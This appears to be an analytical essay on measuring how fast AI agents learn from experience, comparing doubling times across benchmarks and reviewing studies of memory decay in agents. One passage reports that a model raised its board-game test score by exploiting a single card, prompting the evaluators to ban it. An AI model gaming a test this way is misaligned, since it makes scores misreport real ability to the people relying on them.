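| 36.5 | GPT-5.4, 6 hours | GPT-5.5, just under 2 hours | 3 |
| 39.3 | GPT-5.4, 12 hours | GPT-5.5, about 2.8 hours | 4.3 |
| 39.0 | GPT-5.5, about 2.7 hours | Claude Opus 4.8, 2 hours | 1.3 |
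| 48.4 | GPT-5.5, 12 hours | Claude Opus 4.8, about 6.3 hours | 1.9 |

The second row is less reliable because of service failures in GPT-5.4's later hours. Even without that row, the ratios vary too much to establish a trend. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 49 days after GPT-5.4, so a threefold improvement would mean a doubling every 31 days. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 another 35 days later, and the last two rows imply doubling times of 84 and 38 days. Data from three models is far too little to determine which of these rates is right.

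For a high target, the ratio may not exist. GPT-5.4 gained only 0.4 points in its last two hours and ended at 39.3, so it might never reach 48.4, however long it worked.

Prior ability also affects this measure. Suppose two models both gain three points per hour, but one starts at 18 points and the other at 30. The first needs six hours to reach 36 and the second needs two, so the second appears to learn three times as fast even though their rates are equal. The full benchmark is especially vulnerable to this problem because ByteDance Seed matched the models' first scores only on the 18 selected tasks.

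Evaluators could give every model the same half-finished solution and the same record of earlier feedback, then measure how long each takes to reach the target. No model would then get a head start from writing a better first version. A newer model might still know more about what to try next, so the test wouldn't completely remove the effect of prior ability. But it would closely match what happens when a company gives an unfinished project to a new model.

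### Other evidence that newer models learn better

Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* controls better for prior ability. An agent plays a complicated and relatively obscure board game ten times and can keep notes. Its score is the number of objectives, out of 21, it achieves in the better of its last two games. Epoch also runs the same model with only two games, both of which count. The learning score is the difference between the two scores.

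Epoch AI saw little evidence of learning when it introduced the test. At the time of an outside audit in July 2026, the models' learning scores were either negative or indistinguishable from zero. By October, in one version of the test, Claude Opus 5.5 achieved five more objectives with ten games than with two, and other leading models achieved two or three more.

This supports ByteDance Seed's general claim that newer models learn better, but it can't confirm the three-month figure. A rise from zero to five has no doubling time, since doubling zero gives zero. There were also few runs, and Epoch changed the instructions and one of the rules between July and October, which may explain part of the improvement.

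Epoch changed the rule because GPT-6 Astra had sharply raised its score by exploiting a single card that let it avoid much of the game's difficulty. Earlier models had used the card without discovering how powerful it was. Epoch banned it so that the test would measure more than one trick. On a chart of scores by release date, a discovery like this looks the same as a broad improvement in learning.

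*TasteVal* also found that newer agents make better use of a long run. With a budget of 40 GPU-hours, 21% of GPT-5's runs still improved their result after hour 30, compared with 43% of Claude Fable 5.1's. This share roughly doubled over the roughly thirteen months between the two models' releases. The older model o1 often just adjusted the settings of its first valid solution.

*TasteVal*'s performance multiplier, which measures the quality of the final result regardless of how much computation the agent used, grows even more slowly. It doubles every 14.6 months (95% interval 8.4 to 29.8). The compute multiplier, measured on the same research tasks, has recently doubled about five times as fast, so a statement that AI "doubles every three months" means little without the name of the measure.

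### How much experience fits in the context window

Longer context windows let agents keep more of their experience in view. Epoch AI reported that context windows were growing 30-fold per year, in an essay whose example is Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model with a million-token window. That rate is a doubling every 74 days, the same as the rate between GPT-5-Codex and GPT-5.5 on EdgeBench. The match is a coincidence, because context windows are measured in tokens and EdgeBench results in points.

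The leading models don't seem to have kept up this growth in 2026. Another 30-fold increase would have produced windows of about 30 million tokens. In August 2026, Epoch set the higher limit in its board-game tests at about 90% of each model's maximum. That limit was usually 880,000 tokens for GPT models and around 950,000 for the others, so the maximum was still roughly a million. Cost is one likely reason. According to Epoch, Google DeepMind decided against releasing a ten-million-token version of Gemini 1.5 Pro because it was too expensive to run.

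#### Recorded time

Epoch also estimated how much work a window can hold. It assumed that an agent records two screenshots per second and that each takes 250 tokens, so a million tokens last

$$\frac{1{,}000{,}000}{2 \times 250} = 2{,}000 \text{ seconds},$$

or about 33 minutes. By the same calculation, ten million tokens hold almost six hours and ten billion hold nearly eight months of continuous recording.

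Text takes far less space. Epoch estimated that a person reads about 30,000 tokens of text in a working day and thinks another 60,000, and rounded the total up to 100,000. A million-token window could therefore hold between half an hour and ten working days of experience, depending on what the agent records. The agents in most of the tests above work mainly with text, so the half-hour figure would greatly understate how much of their experience fits.

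#### Usable length

A model may also do worse when its window is nearly full. Epoch compared two harness settings in the board game, one that compacted the context at 250,000 tokens and one that waited until the window was about 90% full.

| Model | Score when compacting at 250,000 tokens, relative to the higher limit |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | +13.3 percentage points |
| Claude Opus 5 | +4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | +3.4 |
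| GPT-5.6 Sol | +0.4 |
| Claude Fable 5 | −11.9 |

Four of the five models did at least as well when they used only about a quarter of their context window. GPT-5.5 did better with the shorter context, by almost three of the game's 21 objectives. Only Claude Fable 5 clearly benefited from the longer context, and Epoch later used the lower limit for every other model.

On EdgeBench, by contrast, the larger window helped Claude Opus 4.8. The type of material may explain the difference, because ten games fill the window with old moves and failed plans instead of code the agent needs to read. Epoch's essay mentions that models can give too much weight to earlier mistakes in a long conversation. This explanation is only a guess, and the 3.4-point difference in the game may be partly chance.

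### Why the doubling times can't be exchanged

METR's time horizon is probably the best-known measure of AI progress that has a doubling time. To calculate it, METR measures how long skilled people take to complete a range of tasks, then tests models on the same tasks. The time people take therefore indicates how difficult a task is, according to an account of a talk about the method by AI Engineer, a conference series for software developers. A model with a time horizon of four hours at a 50% success rate completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person four hours.

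The model may work for more or less than those four hours, and it doesn't have to learn anything during the task. Suppose one model repairs such a program in ten minutes on its first attempt. It has shown that it can do a four-hour task, but it hasn't learned from feedback. Another model fails at first, then gradually works out a solution by reading the judge's verdicts. The second model may have the higher learning speed but the shorter time horizon.

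The reported rates of growth look deceptively similar:

| Quantity | Unit | Reported growth |
|---|---|---|
| Context window, up to 2025 | Tokens | Doubles every 74 days |
| Learning speed in EdgeBench | Points gained in two hours | Doubles about every 3 months |
| METR's time horizon since 2024 | Human working time | Doubles every 89 days |
| Compute multiplier in *TasteVal*, recent trend | Ratio | Doubles every 3.0 months |
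| Performance multiplier in *TasteVal* | Ratio | Doubles every 14.6 months |
| Epoch Capabilities Index since September 2024 | Index points | Rises by about 14 points a year |

The 89-day figure comes from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), and METR has since lowered some of the recent values. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the UK AI Security Institute (2026) put the doubling time at 4.2 months for the horizon at an 80% success rate. Even for one measure, the doubling time depends on the required reliability and the period.

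The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks and rises in a roughly straight line, so it has no fixed doubling time. According to Epoch AI, the best score rose from 153.1 with Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 to 161.7 with GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026. If learning speed doubled every three months, it would have more than tripled over the same 156 days. These results are compatible because the index has an arbitrary zero point, which makes its percentage growth meaningless, and a steady rise on one scale can match exponential growth on another.

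The measures also differ in when progress sped up. Epoch AI found that growth in its index accelerated by 90% in April 2024, while METR's time horizon accelerated by 40% in October of that year. Both changes came around the time developers began to train models to reason at length, so they may well share a cause, but that wouldn't imply that the measures grow at the same rate.

To convert one doubling time into another, a forecaster would need to know how the two quantities depend on each other. Suppose learning speed $y$ is proportional to $x^k$, where $x$ is the length of the context window. Their doubling times are then related by

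$$T_y = \frac{T_x}{k}.$$

If learning speed grew with the square root of the window ($k = 0.5$) and the window doubled every three months, learning speed would double only every six months.

The real relationship may not have this form. In EdgeBench's test with Claude Opus 4.8, a context window five times as long added 5.8 points to the two-hour score. Five times is 2.3 doublings, so each doubling added about 2.5 points. If that stayed constant, exponential growth in context length would raise the score only linearly. Even 30-fold growth per year would add only about 12 points a year.

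## Tests of whether accumulated memory makes agents worse

The rates in the previous section compare successive models. An agent's memory also grows while a company keeps using the same agent, and this growth can do harm. The memory may still help, but less than it used to, in which case it needs repair. Or the agent may do worse than it would with no memory, in which case the company should consider deleting the memory. The agent's score falls in both cases, so telling them apart requires also running the agent without its memory.

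### Fifty sessions with a growing memory

*Your Agents Are Aging Too* (Zhu, Ro and colleagues, May 2026) introduces AgingBench, a benchmark that measures how memory holds up with use. The team later added newer models. A program generates a long series of conversations between a user and an assistant in one of six settings, such as research, software planning or a project manager's record of decisions. It plants facts in the conversations, changes some of them later, and adds similar facts about other people or projects.

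Zhu and colleagues tested ten memory systems with six mostly small models from OpenAI and Anthropic, in about 400 runs of 50 to 200 sessions. The main experiments have 50 sessions and about 122,000 tokens in total. At ten checkpoints between sessions 8 and 50, the agent answers questions from its memory, and a program compares the answers with a key. The researchers distinguish four causes of decline.

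The first is compression, in which a summary drops a detail that the agent needs later. For example, a coding agent that condenses months of work into a short summary may lose the version number of a library. Zhu and colleagues' Consolidating system rewrites its memory to fit a fixed length. With GPT-6 Luna, that memory was missing 97% of the test facts by session 50. The system had never stored some of those facts, so not all of the 97% was lost over time.

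Interference happens when an agent retrieves similar entries instead of the right one. For example, an assistant with many clients may retrieve the wrong client's budget. Plain retrieval stores the entire history and looks up passages by similarity, so it loses no facts, but its accuracy on facts that never changed still fell by 37 percentage points between sessions 8 and 50. With GPT-4o-mini, the agent rarely admitted that it didn't know and increasingly gave someone else's value, although its instructions also discouraged it from declining to answer.

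Revision failures occur when a fact changes but the agent keeps using the old version, as when a meal planner still enforces a diet the user has given up. Sonnet 4.6 won less at poker with a notepad than with its full history, possibly because it too relied on an outdated belief, in this case about the previous opponent. Agents in AgingBench also struggled to work out how often a value had changed, even with the full history in context.

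Maintenance can also damage a memory that worked. At session 30, Zhu and colleagues replaced the model that writes the memory but kept the model that answers the questions. For a Consolidating memory that Claude Haiku 4.5 had maintained, the share of facts retained fell 64 percentage points more than in a run without the replacement. The replacement was presumably the newer Haiku 5.5, which retains far fewer facts with this method. A company that upgrades its model and keeps the old memory could therefore lose much of what that memory contained.

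The results for six of the systems with GPT-6 Luna show how differently they fail:

| Memory system | Facts missing at session 50 | Accuracy lost on facts still stored (points) | Outdated answers about changed facts | Extra facts lost after model swap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain retrieval | 0% | 37 | 54% | 0 |
| MemoryOS | 0% | 22 | 85% | 0 |
| Mem0 | 8% | 18 | 35% | 1 |
| SimpleMem | 0% | 11 | 9% | 0 |
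| Notes the model manages itself | 9% | 3 | 6% | 18 |
| Consolidating | 97% | 17 | 4% | −1 |

Systems that keep everything tend to return old versions, while those that consolidate memories track the latest values but lose facts that never changed. No system is best in every respect, as Zhu and colleagues conclude, but some come close. With Claude Haiku 5.5, self-managed notes lost only 1%, 3%, 4% and 0% on the same four measures, so serious decline within fifty sessions isn't inevitable.

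AgingBench can't show that an agent would be better off without memory, because an agent without memory couldn't answer questions about the user's past. But a confident wrong answer can do more damage than "I don't know". Accuracy fell further when Zhu and colleagues turned the questions into requests, such as drafting an email to "my gym", where the agent has to realize that it needs a stored fact. Most of the failed replies looked complete, and only a minority asked the user for the missing information.

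### Finding the step that failed

To find out whether a wrong answer comes from writing, retrieving or using a memory, Zhu and colleagues ask the same questions under three conditions. In the first, with accuracy $A_1$, the agent works normally. In the second, with accuracy $A_2$, a perfect search finds the relevant entries in the agent's own memory. In the third, with accuracy $A_3$, the agent receives the relevant passages from the original conversations. The errors are then

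$$\text{retrieval} = A_2 - A_1, \qquad \text{writing} = A_3 - A_2, \qquad \text{use} = 1 - A_3.$$

Suppose an agent answers 50% of questions correctly with its own search, 70% with perfect search and 95% with the original passages. Retrieval accounts for 20 points of error, writing the notes for 25 and using the information for 5. Better search could recover at most 20 points, because the store doesn't hold the rest of the missing information in usable form. A stronger model for reading the notes would help even less.

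Some systems put their entire memory into the prompt and have no search step. For these, the evaluator checks whether the correct value appears in the memory text. If it does and the agent still misses it, Zhu and colleagues count that as a reading error.

The method identifies a likely fault, but repairing that fault may not recover all the lost points. If the memory lacks a fact that the agent's search would have missed anyway, the method counts the failure as a writing error. Once the agent starts storing the fact, it will still fail because its search doesn't find it.

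### Notes that a model keeps rewriting

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), a different group from the developers of ACE, compared agents with and without memory in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*. In their experiments, a model turns records of completed tasks into written lessons and revises the lessons as more records arrive. The agent then attempts test tasks with the lessons in its context. Many of the records came from correct solutions, so mistakes in the recorded solutions can't explain the failures in those tests.

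On ScienceWorld, a text simulation of science experiments, each update added four records. The agent's score peaked at around update 20, after about 80 records, then declined through update 100, in some cases ending below the score without memory. On WebShop, a simulated online store, the success rate was 64% with lessons from 8 records but 20% with lessons from 128, the same as with no memory.

One test used 19 ARC puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without memory. The model updated its lessons after each puzzle, with the correct solutions available every time. After ten rounds, it solved only 10 of the 19 puzzles (52.6%), though the paper's text gives slightly different figures in different places. When the model instead wrote its lessons in a single pass over all the solutions, it still solved every puzzle.

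The fall from 100% to 52.6% probably overstates the damage. Zhang and colleagues chose puzzles that the model had already solved, and a model that succeeds once may fail on the next attempt even without any memory. They also ran a larger test with 33 puzzles and ten runs, which gives a fairer comparison:

| Memory | Average accuracy | Puzzles solved in at least one of ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.5% | 33 of 33 |
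| After 1 round of updates | 55.1% | 22 of 33 |
| After 10 rounds of updates | 38.5% | 20 of 33 |

Here the loss after ten rounds is still large, at 20 points. The first round hardly changed the average, but the agent now failed 11 puzzles every time, so it must have solved the other 22 in about 83% of attempts. The lessons seem to have made the agent more consistent, helping it on some puzzles and ruling out the right approach on others.

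#### Agents in charge of their own memory

One possible objection is that these systems forced the model to rewrite its notes on a fixed schedule. Zhang and colleagues therefore let agents in OpenCode, a general programming harness, inspect, revise and delete their own notes as they liked. The accuracy was:

| Model | No memory | Peak | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
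| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

All four agents declined from their peak scores, but a peak is partly luck, and by definition no later score can be higher. Comparing the agents with their no-memory scores is more reliable. By step 400, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were each 10 points below their no-memory scores, GLM 5.2 was level, and Sonnet 5 was still 8 points ahead. The average was 3 points below, which is too small a difference to prove that memory did harm, but most of its earlier benefit had disappeared.

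#### What goes wrong in the rewriting

The lessons can become too general. In ALFWorld, a simulated household, some tasks require the agent to put an object somewhere and others require it to clean the object first. If a lesson from one kind of task loses the condition for when it applies, it can mislead the agent on the other kind. A single bad entry can also lower an agent's success rate. In WebShop, one stored workflow encouraged the agent to keep clicking through pages of results instead of buying something, and deleting it raised the success rate.

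Zhang and colleagues then restricted what GPT-5.4 could do at each update. With normal rewriting, its accuracy on a stream of ARC puzzles was 43.2%. When it could add and delete notes but not edit them, accuracy rose to 64.0%. When it could only add notes, accuracy was 50.0% if it saw the old notes while writing new ones and 70.0% if it didn't. Editing old notes and seeing them while writing new ones therefore each lowered accuracy by about 20 points. With only the original records and no lessons, accuracy was 76.6%.

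ACE sometimes does better than keeping records. On AppWorld with Claude Haiku 4.5, ACE reached 74% and the best set of records reached 70%. In ALFWorld with GPT-5.4-mini, however, the original records raised success from 54% to 90%, compared with 79% for ACE. ACE may sometimes hold up well partly because it uses separate bullet points, which avoid rewriting the entire store.

Zhang and colleagues also report that seven memory systems, including Mem0 and ACE, each declined from their peak in at least one setting. They tested each system in several settings, so chance alone could produce a decline in one of them, which weakens this evidence. A longer prompt doesn't explain the main result, because padding the prompt to about 790,000 tokens changed accuracy by less than 4 points.

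### Decline caused by the agent's earlier work

An agent can also run into problems without remembering anything, if it has to build on its own bad work. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 36 programming problems divided into 196 checkpoints. In one problem, the agent writes a tool that searches Python files, then at later checkpoints adds support for other programming languages, more complex search patterns and automatic corrections. The agent starts each checkpoint with its existing code but no earlier conversation, so its earlier mistakes can affect later work only through the files.

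None of the 15 models fully solved a problem. The best, GPT-5.5, passed all the tests at 14.8% of checkpoints. Across the models, the share of solutions that passed the tests of core functions fell from 64.6% at the start to 35.5% at the end, and the cost per checkpoint more than doubled.

Orlanski and colleagues also measured the quality of the code. Their erosion score is the share of a program's complexity in functions with more than ten independent paths, counting longer functions more heavily. The score rose in 77% of the agents' runs, compared with 53% of the histories of 473 Python projects written mostly by people. The comparison is imperfect because many of those projects were already mature, whereas the agents started from nothing. In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 kept adding cases to the main function, which grew from 38 lines to 240.

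The lower pass rate doesn't prove that the old code caused the failures, either. Later features may be harder, and a program must still pass the tests from earlier checkpoints, so one early mistake can make it fail repeatedly. A better control would be to give some agents a clean solution to the previous checkpoint and others their own code, then have both groups add the same feature.

Instructions to write cleaner code improved the code's initial quality but usually didn't stop it from getting worse. With these instructions, GPT-5.5's erosion score fell from 0.49 to 0.21, but the share of checkpoints it passed also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%.

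#### Sessions that never reset

In a real job, an agent's old notes and files accumulate together. *No Reset* (Froger et al., 2026), a paper under review for a 2027 conference, studied this. According to *Persistent Agents Need Sequential RL to Perform* (Voss, 2026), it turned two existing benchmarks, GAIA2 and SWE-Bench Pro, into sequences of tasks in which the agent's conversation, memory, files and earlier actions all carried over. Agents that did well on separate tasks became noticeably less reliable in these sequences, though Voss doesn't say by how much.

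An agent's performance could decline because of a false note, a broken file or a crowded context. To separate the effects of memory and files, an evaluator could give the agent the same later task with its own memory or an empty one, and with its own files or clean ones. Running all four combinations would show how much harm the memory and the files each cause, and whether they are worse together.

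Restarting the conversation is a common remedy. In *Is this machine playing?* (2026), agents that ran for many hours often fell into idle loops, even with compaction. Restarting the session every hour helped if the agents updated their notes first. This fits the EdgeBench result that agents did no worse on average when they started a new conversation but kept their files and notes.

*LongDS-Bench* (2026), which tests long data-analysis tasks, found that a reset helped when the agent had been doing badly and hurt when it had been doing well. A reset could have this effect because it removes both errors and useful work, but chance would produce the same pattern. The study grouped tasks by their accuracy without a reset, then compared the reset runs with those same scores. Even if the reset had no effect, tasks with unlucky first runs would tend to score higher the second time, and tasks with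 lucky ones would tend to score lower.

### Why other tests miss the decline

Best-so-far scoring, which EdgeBench uses, hides these declines. DeepSeek V4 Pro's fall from 40% to 18% would look like a flat line at 40%. So the EdgeBench learning curves can't show whether an agent's notes or files were getting worse, even over 72 hours.

A short test can end before the decline begins. On ScienceWorld, performance peaked after about 80 records, but four of the six tasks in *Continual Learning Bench* have 40 problems or fewer. Records and problems aren't directly comparable, but a ScienceWorld test of that length would have shown only the improvement.

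Averages can hide a decline even in a longer test. Suppose memory adds 20 points on each of the first 50 problems and subtracts 10 on each of the next 50. The average gain is 5 points, which looks like a modest success, but the agent would now do better without its memory. Evaluators need to report the gain separately for each part of the sequence and continue the test well past the point where the gain stops rising.

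The tasks must also include situations where memory can cause errors. For example, an agent can give an outdated answer only if a fact has changed, and it can confuse clients' budgets only if it has more than one client.

### Whether the decline can be prevented

Better models may write better notes. In AgingBench, self-managed notes had lost 76% of the facts by session 50 with GPT-4o-mini and 9% with GPT-6 Luna. With Claude, the loss fell from 17% for Haiku 4.5 to 1% for Haiku 5.5. But a stronger model helps only with the steps it performs. Plain retrieval lost 37 points to interference with both GPT models, because the search still failed to return the right passage. In the Consolidating system, where the summary was too short to hold everything, Haiku 5.5 lost 88% of the facts and Haiku 4.5 lost 30%.

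Memory also has less room to help stronger models and more room to hurt them, because they already get more answers right without it. GPT-5.5 solved 78% of the puzzles in the OpenCode test without notes, so bad advice could spoil many correct answers.

Another option is to keep complete logs so that the agent can check its notes. In *Forget Freely, Grep Later*, Yang, Shi and Zhao (2026) gave agents a plain-text record of everything that had happened and a tool for searching it by text pattern. On ContextBench, a recall test, the agents answered 95% to 97% of questions correctly, while methods that discarded information reached at most 21%. On another test, with several research questions per session, the searchable log beat summaries alone by 8.8 points. Yang and colleagues had trained the model, Qwen3.5-9B, to use these methods, so a model without that training might benefit less.

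Logs can restore a missing detail, but only if the agent suspects that something is missing and knows what to search for. Logs also contain every outdated value, unmarked unless the harness adds dates or version numbers. Repairing the notes has received little attention. Ding and colleagues surveyed 435 works and found that researchers had concentrated more on accumulating and retrieving information than on correcting or removing it. They describe rollback, which undoes a bad entry and its consequences, as the rarest capability.

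Training may help too. Froger and colleagues trained agents on long series of tasks so they could learn how earlier actions affect later ones. Voss reports that this made the agents more reliable and that the benefit carried over to other kinds of tasks, but gives no figures. Because this training produces a new model, a company would still need to test how it handles the notes and files the old model left.

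## Reports from developers and from agents in use

Companies that build or use agents with memory also publish results, some from real work instead of benchmarks. Many of these companies sell the system they are measuring, so what they compared it with matters a great deal.

### Anthropic's tests with a database and a video game

On 6 November 2026, Anthropic published *The components of agent memory*, a study of how Claude agents write, check and organize their notes. One of its tests used the database task from *Continual Learning Bench*. According to IT之家, a Chinese technology news site, Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 0.838 with memory and 0.655 without it, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 averaged 0.833 with memory and 0.644 without it.

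Asawa and colleagues set the maximum for this task at 1.0. If Anthropic kept their scoring, the normalized gain of Opus 5.5 was

$$\frac{0.838 - 0.655}{1 - 0.655} = 0.53,$$

or 53%, and Sonnet 5.5 had the same. With a wrong answer counted as 15 queries, memory reduced the average cost of a question for Opus 5.5 from 5.2 queries to 2.4.

In June, the best result on this task came from Claude Code with the older Sonnet 4.6:

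| Agent | Without memory | With memory | Gain | Normalized gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 0.21 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 44% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 0.644 | 0.833 | 0.189 | 53% |
| Opus 5.5 | 0.655 | 0.838 | 0.183 | 53% |

The newer models gained only about half as many points, because even without memory they scored higher than the older agent did with it. Their normalized gain is larger because they had less room to improve. Newer models therefore appear to learn less from experience when measured by points gained and more when measured by normalized gain, but neither conclusion is safe because the harness may have changed too. In the June tests, Claude Code had a higher normalized gain on this task than any system that only kept its plain history, including one with the same model, so a better harness could explain some or all of the rise from 44% to 53%.

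Anthropic sells both the models and a memory system for them, so it has an interest in a good result. But the benchmark is public, and others can repeat the test. Including the other five tasks would be worthwhile, since agents had already learned more on the database task than on most of those.

Anthropic also had two models play the video game Pokémon Red, in which a player collects badges by defeating the leaders of gyms. Each model could keep notes in a folder. Qubit's *Az Anthropic álmodni tanítja az AI-modelljeit, hogy kijavítsák a saját emlékeiket*, from a Hungarian news site, gives the results after about 10,000 steps:

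| | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Files | 413 | 10 |
| Characters of notes | Almost 1,000,000 | About 43,000 |
| Badges | 1 | 4 |

Sonnet 3.7 often opened a separate file for each battle, item or character, and many of these notes were soon out of date. Fable 5 wrote down the strategies it had tried and the rules it had worked out, and left out anything it could read off the screen, such as its money or its position on the map. Anthropic attributes Fable 5's advantage to this selectiveness.

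That may be part of the reason, but the comparison can't show it. Thomas points out in *Claude tournait en rond dans Pokémon* that Anthropic describes only one game per model. Fable 5 also came out more than a year after Sonnet 3.7 and probably plays better whatever its notes contain. Qubit mentions that Sonnet 3.7 once spent 17 steps just creating and deleting files. That is less than 0.2% of the game, so tidying can explain the gap only if it happened very often. A fairer test would have Fable 5 play several games with its own notes, several with no notes, and several with instructions to record everything.

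#### Correcting a false note

A second Pokémon test has a much better control, because both runs used the same folder of notes. The player has to cross Mt. Moon, a cave entered from the west and exited in the east. Claude had wrongly noted that the Pokémon Center, a building near the entrance, was on the east side, so whenever it left the building, it believed that it had already crossed the mountain. It fell off the same one-way ledge three times, walked back to the previous town and never reached Cerulean City, on the far side of the cave.

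Anthropic then applied offline consolidation to the folder. The model compared its notes with the word-for-word log of the session, found the mistake and corrected it. With the corrected note, the agent went straight back into the cave and reached Cerulean City in just under 2,000 steps.

The log probably made the difference, because it let the model check a specific claim against the original record. In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, models often damaged their lessons by repeatedly rewriting them. But this is a single case, with a folder that contained a serious error, so it doesn't show how often consolidation corrects a false note and how often it spoils a true one. Evaluators could measure both by checking a few hundred notes against the logs before and after consolidation.

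Anthropic also found that its more advanced models did better when researchers told them only that they could take notes for later tasks and let them decide what to write. But in *Continual-ARC*, small models needed detailed instructions before their notes were much use, so the need for such instructions may shrink as models improve.

### Building a wiki between sessions

Consolidation can also produce new reference material. Anthropic tested this on about 350,000 internal documents from Stainless, a software company it bought in May 2026. The documents contain roughly 420 million tokens, hundreds of times more than fits in a context window. Over 128 sessions, agents running Claude Opus 5 wrote, corrected and extended a wiki based on them.

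Anthropic measured the wiki's quality using 25 questions, each with several grading criteria. An agent that could read only the wiki met 13% of the criteria after 2 sessions of consolidation and 48% after 128. The number of sessions doubled six times over that range, so each doubling added about 6 percentage points on average.

Even the finished wiki was less useful than an ordinary search of the original documents, which let the agent meet 53% of the criteria (54% according to IT之家). Using both gave the best result, 61%, so the wiki added about 8 points to search alone, equivalent to two of the 25 questions. A company that already has a search tool would get only this smaller benefit, not the improvement from 13% to 48%.

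The wiki also saved about 20,000 tokens per question. If the agents read each document once while writing the wiki, they would have to answer about 21,000 questions before saving as many tokens as they had read. Better answers might make the wiki worthwhile much sooner.

The benefit was larger in another test, which used documents about mergers and acquisitions. Portfolio, a Hungarian business news site, reports that Claude answered 87% of questions correctly with its own wiki and 73% with direct search. The questions required Claude to connect several sources, and a wiki can record those connections in advance.

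In both tests, the agents studied existing documents, not the results of their own work. The tests show that an agent can prepare useful material between sessions, but not that it gets better at a job by doing it.

Consolidation uses a lot of computation, so Anthropic recommends checking some notes more often than others, especially those that go out of date quickly or that the agent uses often. Notes that the harness inserts at the start of every task need particular care, since an error in one affects all later work.

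### What customers report

Anthropic also publishes results from customers on its product page for agent memory. Rakuten reports 97% fewer first-pass errors, 27% lower cost and 34% lower latency (the time users wait for a result). Wisedocs, which uses agents to verify documents, reports 30% faster verification. Netflix and Ando describe how they use the product but give no figures.

The page omits how Rakuten counted errors and what it compared them with. The baseline could be the same agent without memory, an older system, or the agent's first week of use. In the last case, the 97% would include the effect of anything else that improved after that week, such as clearer instructions from staff.

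The meaning of the figure also depends on which errors Rakuten counted. Suppose an agent used to make 100 errors a month and now makes 3. If these are all the errors in its first drafts, the improvement is very large. If Rakuten counted only mistakes that someone had already corrected, the agent rarely repeats a known mistake, which is useful but is little evidence of how it handles new problems.

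The lower cost and latency make it less likely that the agent avoids errors simply by working longer on each job. But the cost may not include maintaining the memory, such as consolidating it between sessions.

Anthropic wants to sell the product, and its customers want to show that their investment paid off, so both have a reason to report good results. A company whose agents got worse with memory would be unlikely to appear on the page. The figures are therefore examples of what some customers say they achieved, and a new customer may not get the same results.

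#### Memories from working agents

Letta, a company that develops software for agents with memory, gives a less favourable account of memory in use. Its private benchmark, Context-Bench V2, reproduces failures that Letta found in the records of working agents. Each test agent starts with a memory modelled on that of one of Letta's own agents, such as an office manager or a support agent. Many of these memories had become messy over time, so Letta tests each scenario with both the messy memory and a cleaned-up version.

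In one scenario, the agent's memory already held three dated corrections about office orders when a user complained again. Claude Fable 5 worked out a general rule, while GPT-5.6 Luna just added a fourth correction. In another scenario, Claude Sonnet 5 deleted a genuine instruction from its memory after mistaking it for an outsider's attack. An agent can therefore lose a correct lesson even when the memory store is working properly.

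Letta also found that models that program well don't always maintain a memory well. GLM-5.2 does well on programming benchmarks but was among the weakest models at writing and repairing notes.

Like Anthropic, Letta sells a product that benefits from interest in agent memory. Outsiders can't check its scores, because the benchmark is private and another language model grades the answers. The scenarios are also artificial and short, so they show which mistakes agents make with an old memory, but not whether a company's agent improved as its memory grew over months.

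### A fortyfold rise in one game

*Self-Improving Agent Networks Without Fine-Tuning* (2026), from the IT services company Cognizant, reports that a group of agents playing a business game raised its score from 12,121 in the first episode to 483,019 in the seventh. The model weights stayed the same, and nobody intervened between episodes.

The game is Mini Amusement Parks, introduced as a test of business decisions by Aroca-Ouellette, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues (2025) in *Mini Amusement Parks (MAPs)*. The player manages an amusement park and makes one decision a day, such as building a ride, hiring a mechanic or paying for research into better attractions. Cognizant used the medium difficulty level, where an episode lasts 100 days.

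Cognizant's system has a coordinator and six specialist agents, including ones for rides, shops and staff. The agents read playbooks of strategies but can't edit them during the game. After each episode, the harness evaluates the result, keeps strategies that worked, discards those that failed and rewrites the playbooks for the next episode.

This may well be a real improvement. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues had tried a simpler method, in which a model spent 100 practice days in the game and wrote notes to use later. They concluded that the models failed to learn how the game worked. Cognizant's stricter evaluation of past episodes may have helped, but Cognizant may also have used stronger models.

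However, a company can't use the factor of 40 to judge how fast such a system learns in general, because it depends heavily on a single poor result at the start. If the first episode had scored 24,242 instead of 12,121, the increase would have been only 20-fold. That difference is 2.5% of the final score, and the first score could easily vary by that much in another attempt, since both the models' decisions and the visitors' behaviour are partly random.

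Profits in the game also compound, because the player can reinvest them. Suppose two parks start with the same value and each grows at a constant rate, but the second park's daily growth factor is 3.8% larger. After 100 days, the second park is worth about 42 times as much as the first, since $1.038^{100} \approx 42$. Parks in the game don't grow this evenly, but the example shows how slightly better decisions can lead to a much larger final value. On a task without compounding, the same improvement in decisions might raise the score by a few percent.

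The fold increase also depends on where the scale's zero is set. If the game added 100,000 points to every score, perhaps to count the value of the land, the parks would rank in the same order and the agents would have learned exactly as much, but the scores would rise only 5.2-fold, from 112,121 to 583,019.

A doubling time calculated from Cognizant's result is a poor guide to later scores. The score rose 40-fold over the six steps from the first episode to the seventh, so it doubled about every 1.1 episodes. At that rate, it would reach 19 million after six more episodes, which is very unlikely in a park with 400 squares and a limit of 100 days. The calculation also doesn't apply to another game, let alone to a company's accounts.

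The score has no stated maximum either, so an evaluator can't calculate the normalized gain without choosing one. Expert players' scores could serve as a reference. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues found that experts scored 15.3 times as much as the best AI system at medium difficulty, and Cognizant says humans outperform the strongest published AI agents by about tenfold. An evaluator could report how much of the gap to the experts each episode closes.

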